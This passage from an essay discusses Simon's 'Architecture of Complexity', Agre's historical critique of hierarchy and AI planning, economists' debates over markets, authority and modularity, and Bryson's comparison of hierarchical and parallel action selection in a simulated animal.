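Agre's work on planning was historical as well as technical. In the 1997 chapter, he connects early AI with research during the Second World War and with what the historian Paul Edwards calls the "closed world", a Cold War picture of the whole world as one large technical system in which human minds are nodes in a hierarchical network of command and control. Agre says it would be unfair to accuse the founders of AI of conforming to the wishes of their military funders. He adds that the Pengi paper became popular partly because the American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots, and that he "cannot know" whether changes in military thinking had influenced him without his realizing it.

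This resembles the historical argument that Foss attributes to the 2003 essay. Agre had also linked hierarchy in AI to Simon before the essay. He traced the division of goals into subgoals to GPS, and in both the thesis and the 1997 chapter he cited *The Sciences of the Artificial* on modularity, a principle he said AI researchers regarded as "akin to a law of nature but much harder to define." Early editions of that book already included "The Architecture of Complexity." Agre drew these links himself, but it is an inference that they led to the essay, or that Edwards's closed world is connected to the context Agre had in mind for Simon. Foss mentions neither planning nor Pengi in his summary.

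Agre does not mention any program, model or experiment in the essay, and his own remarks make it unlikely that he built or ran one for it. He explained in 1997 that he had left computing because he had said everything he could say through programs, and that combining criticism with technical work was probably no longer his path. He was still interested in formal methods to some extent. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) offered formal tools for describing how the conventions that people and machines maintain in their surroundings make activity easier to compute. But he had come to think that AI researchers were wrong to demand a working alternative from every critic, and that conceptual criticism was a contribution in its own right, so by his standard the essay on Simon did not need to come with a program like Pengi.

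When the program Pengi had difficulty keeping track of bees, Agre discovered that he had held on to an assumption he meant to reject. A claim about what Simon could see in 1962 can't be tested by running a program, so readers have to judge it from Simon's text and the historical record.

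## Where Simon, Agre and their readers disagree

### Hierarchy, authority and markets

Foss mentioned Agre's essay while making his own complaint that Simon favored organizations over markets. He gave two examples, "The Architecture of Complexity" and an article Simon published almost thirty years later. The later article, *Organizations and Markets* (Simon, 1991), supports him. In it, Simon argued that modern industrial economies are better described as "organizational economies" than as market economies, and he criticized economists for neglecting authority when they explain how firms work.

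The 1962 article is much weaker evidence. Mahoney replies that it leaves open whether markets or authority will coordinate the subsystems, which follows from its definition of hierarchy, since that definition covers even molecules. Mahoney also recalls that the economist Roy Radner asked, around 1992, whether hierarchy in Simon's sense requires a chain of command. Simon thought it did not, and he still held this view in a commentary he drafted with Mie Augier in December 2000, shortly before his death. But in 1993 he and James March, his co-author on *Organizations*, wrote that nesting units within one another makes formal authority easier to use.

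Fiori (2010), in *Is H.A. Simon a Theoretician of Decentralized Planning?*, answers complaints like Foss's in more depth by comparing Simon with the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek. (Planning here means directing an economy or a firm, not planning in AI.) Hayek argued that prices coordinate people whose scattered knowledge no central planner could collect. Simon agreed with him about the limits of human knowledge but denied that these limits always favor markets. March and Simon proposed a test in the first edition of *Organizations* (1958). They assumed that an economy is more complex in wartime than in peacetime. If Hayek were right, governments at war should therefore rely more on prices, but in practice they partly replace prices with central planning.

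March and Simon's example was British aircraft production in the Second World War, which the economist Ely Devons had helped to plan. The planners could not handle all the details, so they delegated decisions to largely self-contained units. March and Simon concluded that "decentralization without prices" is possible. Fiori finds the test partly unconvincing, because March and Simon relied on a single country and did not show that a war economy is more complex rather than just exceptional. A country at war also has one overriding goal, which makes central direction easier than in peacetime. The example shows that planning can be decentralized, but not that it would do better than markets in ordinary times.

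Near-decomposability weakens the case for authority. Augier and Simon imagine a machine with two components. If the best design for each component does not depend on the other, separate designers can produce them and someone else can assemble them. If the designs do depend on each other, an organization that coordinates them will do better than a pure market. As the need for coordination shrinks, they write, the choice between organizations and markets "approaches a toss-up." Simon favored organizations because he believed that modern production, with its variety and constant innovation, needs a lot of coordination. That judgment about modern economies does not follow from his theory of hierarchy.

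Another economist, Langlois (2023), used the same theory to defend markets. *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules* describes private property as a modular system in which each owner is a module, the law keeps outsiders from interfering inside it, and owners deal with one another through an interface of prices. A theory that can support both Hayek's conclusions and Simon's does not by itself favor authority. Foss is right about Simon's economics, but he reads too much of it into the 1962 article.

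### Where the idea came from and whether it is true

Simon's theory could reflect its time and still be true. The theorem about nearly decomposable matrices would hold no matter who had commissioned the work. The claim that most complex systems can be described by such matrices is easier to challenge, because Simon supported it partly with a list of examples. A historical explanation can weaken that evidence, since someone who lives among large corporations may overlook other kinds of system. To show that the claim is false, a critic also has to examine organisms and companies.

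Agre objects to Simon's watchmaker parable, in which the subassemblies come first. Fiori quotes a passage from the 2003 essay in which Agre says that "very little biological structure above the cellular level" came from joining parts that had once been independent. Agre adds that modern corporations did not get most of their hierarchy by assembling existing components either. Their leaders "discovered through trial and error the need to impose such structures."

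The evidence supports Agre on organisms. Hearts and lungs never lived separately, and both develop from a single fertilized egg. But his phrase "above the cellular level" excludes the mitochondria inside our cells, which fit Simon's account well because they descend from free-living bacteria. The evidence on companies is more mixed. General Motors grew by buying existing carmakers such as Buick and Cadillac, but its managers only later worked out how the divisions should relate to the head office. Agre also gives authority a role in creating corporate hierarchies, whereas Simon's account of evolution doesn't require anyone to be in charge.

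But Simon had a second argument for hierarchy, which does not depend on assembly. In a 2000 article that Fiori quotes, he wrote that organs can adapt more easily "if the heart can be designed without redesigning the lungs." This could be true even if the heart had never existed by itself. Augier and Simon argue more generally that when two components affect each other strongly, a change that improves one may make the other worse, and evolution can get stuck at a mediocre design. Nearly independent components can improve separately. They cite simulations by Koen Frenken, Luigi Marengo and Marco Valente in which nearly decomposable systems competed with equally complex systems that lacked this property but had comparable mutation rates. The nearly decomposable systems soon greatly outnumbered the others. Agre's objection therefore weakens the parable more than it weakens Simon's conclusion.

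In his commentary with Augier, Simon traces the idea to his work with Ando, which a 1947 paper by the economist Richard Goodwin had stimulated. This account has little to do with the institutions of the 1960s. Simon pictured the nearly decomposable matrix first, and this led him to the example of the building. Goodwin's paper was about markets in which production lags behind demand, so at least one source of the idea was the study of markets rather than of corporations or government departments. When Simon was publishing his talk, the journal's editor suggested putting "social science" in the title, and Simon insisted that his ideas applied to structured systems in general. However, he was recalling this some forty years later, and people can usually name a paper that influenced them more easily than they can describe the influence of their surroundings.

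Other explanations start from Simon's career. Esther-Mirjam Sent applied Simon's views about science to his own research in *Sent simulating Simon simulating scientists*, and concluded that a search for complex, hierarchical systems connected his work in many disciplines. This helps to explain why he put molecules and companies in the same article, but not why he began the search. Spender attributes it to the influence of Chester Barnard, the telephone executive, but in his comment he offers no evidence beyond the stories he says Barnard's biographer could tell. Fiori traces Simon's views on economic planning to the University of Chicago in the 1930s, where the political scientist Charles Merriam and his colleagues taught that democracy and efficiency both require conscious coordination. Simon also worked with the head of an association of city managers on ways to measure public services.

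These explanations are compatible with one another and with a weaker version of Agre's historical claim. Barnard's telephone company and the city governments Simon studied were also part of his historical setting. Simon could have found a mathematical pattern in Goodwin's work and recognized it in organizations because he already knew them well.

### How weak the links between subsystems are

Augier and Simon end their commentary by suggesting that competition leads "many, possibly all" of the world's complex systems to become nearly decomposable, a stronger claim than Simon made in 1962. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's 1962 article, agrees with Simon that hierarchy is essential to complex systems. He says that researchers who had pictured such systems as flat could have saved themselves trouble by taking the article seriously. But he thinks it "a little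 optimistic" to assume that the connections cutting across a hierarchy matter less than those within it. Those connections are nonlinear (their effects need not be proportional to their causes), so nobody can predict them in a general way.

In Simon's building, heat that leaks slowly through a wall has a small effect on the next room, and half as much heat has half the effect. A wisp of smoke passing through the same wall may do nothing, or it may set off an alarm that empties the building. Simon and Ando assumed linear relationships, so their results apply to the heat but not to the smoke alarm. Cilliers proposes that complex systems are decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. His objection is a good reason to doubt that near-decomposability is universal, but it gives little help in deciding where near-decomposability fails, because he does not say how to measure the two properties.

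Langlois compares birds with airplanes. A bird's flight involves many more nonlinear interactions than an airplane's, because a bird's wings both propel and steer it. The Wright brothers succeeded where imitators of birds had failed partly because they separated propulsion from control. Yet a bird is still a hierarchy of organs, tissues and cells, so natural selection can evidently produce a successful hierarchy in which important functions are closely interdependent.

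Engineers often have to create weak links deliberately. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s, wanted every programmer to know about every part. Each programmer had a workbook documenting the whole system. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and about 150 pages changed every day. David Parnas later proposed the opposite principle, now standard in programming, that each module should hide its inner workings from the others. Modules then communicate only through an agreed interface, and a programmer can change one without studying the rest.

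This approach has drawbacks. Langlois points out that if the phone rarely rang, Tempus might make a more accurate watch than Hora, because he could adjust every part to every other. In the 1990s carmakers tried to copy the computer industry by buying large, complete subsystems from suppliers and bolting them together. They soon gave this up, or in Langlois's words "abandoned Hora for Tempus," because a car's parts depend on one another more than a computer's do, and the companies were losing the knowledge they needed to control quality. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2003) found with a simulation that dividing a system too finely can also destabilize it.

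Later models also complicate the simulations that Augier and Simon relied on. Langlois reports work by Marengo and Giovanni Dosi suggesting that a modular system finds a good design quickly but is more likely to miss the best one. He also cites Frenken and a colleague for the view that a system adapting to a fixed environment needs the right degree of modularity rather than the most. Marengo and Frenken had both worked on the earlier simulations, so the disagreement is mainly about what the models assume. Langlois thinks modularity helps most with innovation, because people can replace or recombine parts without redesigning everything. If he is right, near-decomposability should be most common where systems have had to keep changing, which is a narrower claim than "possibly all."

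### Bryson's test of hierarchical control

A related AI experiment from around 2000 tested whether an agent in a dangerous, changing world does better by concentrating on one thing at a time or by weighing all its goals at once. Joanna Bryson, who ran it, disagreed with the many researchers who had by then rejected hierarchical control as too rigid for such a world. Her *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* used a simulated environment that Toby Tyrrell had built in 1993. In it, a small male animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, groom itself, return to its den at night and mate. It usually misperceives anything that is not right next to it. The score is the number of times it mates in its life.

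Tyrrell had compared several ways of controlling the animal and judged his own, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), to be nearly optimal. In ERP, every part of the controller stays active and helps choose each action, so the animal can choose a compromise that serves several goals. Bryson's system, Edmund, ranks the animal's drives. At each step it selects the most urgent drive that applies and follows a single branch of the hierarchy below it. It checks the drives again after each basic action, so a predator can still interrupt a search for food.

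Bryson ran the two systems in Tyrrell's standard world and his three variants, and then repeated the comparison with much less food. These are the average scores:

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (altered visibility) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (poorer navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
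| Variant 3 (altered movement and energy costs) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund won clearly in three of the four worlds. ERP won in the third variant, where some activities used much less energy, even after Bryson had revised Edmund with that world in mind. With normal food, Edmund's four scores averaged about 8.5 and ERP's about 8.3, a difference too small to be statistically significant. With scarce food, the averages were about 8.3 and 6.1, and the difference was significant. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 adjustable thresholds against ERP's 264 weights, and Bryson wrote it in about six days of programming.

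Part of Edmund's success came from tuning. Bryson tried random values for six of the thresholds in 4,400 runs, retested the most promising sets of values, and found one that raised the average score by 25 percent. Tyrrell had designed ERP for the same environment, so both systems benefited from a designer who knew the task.

The experiment compares two ways of using a hierarchy. Edmund follows one branch at a time, while ERP keeps every branch active, so the result does not show whether having a hierarchy is better than having none. Edmund's success supports Simon's view that an agent can often ignore most of its surroundings, at least in worlds like Tyrrell's. It is also compatible with Agre's criticism of planning. Edmund uses a hierarchy of goals written in advance, but it chooses each action according to the current situation, much like the agent in Agre's thesis that makes breakfast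 without first planning the whole meal.
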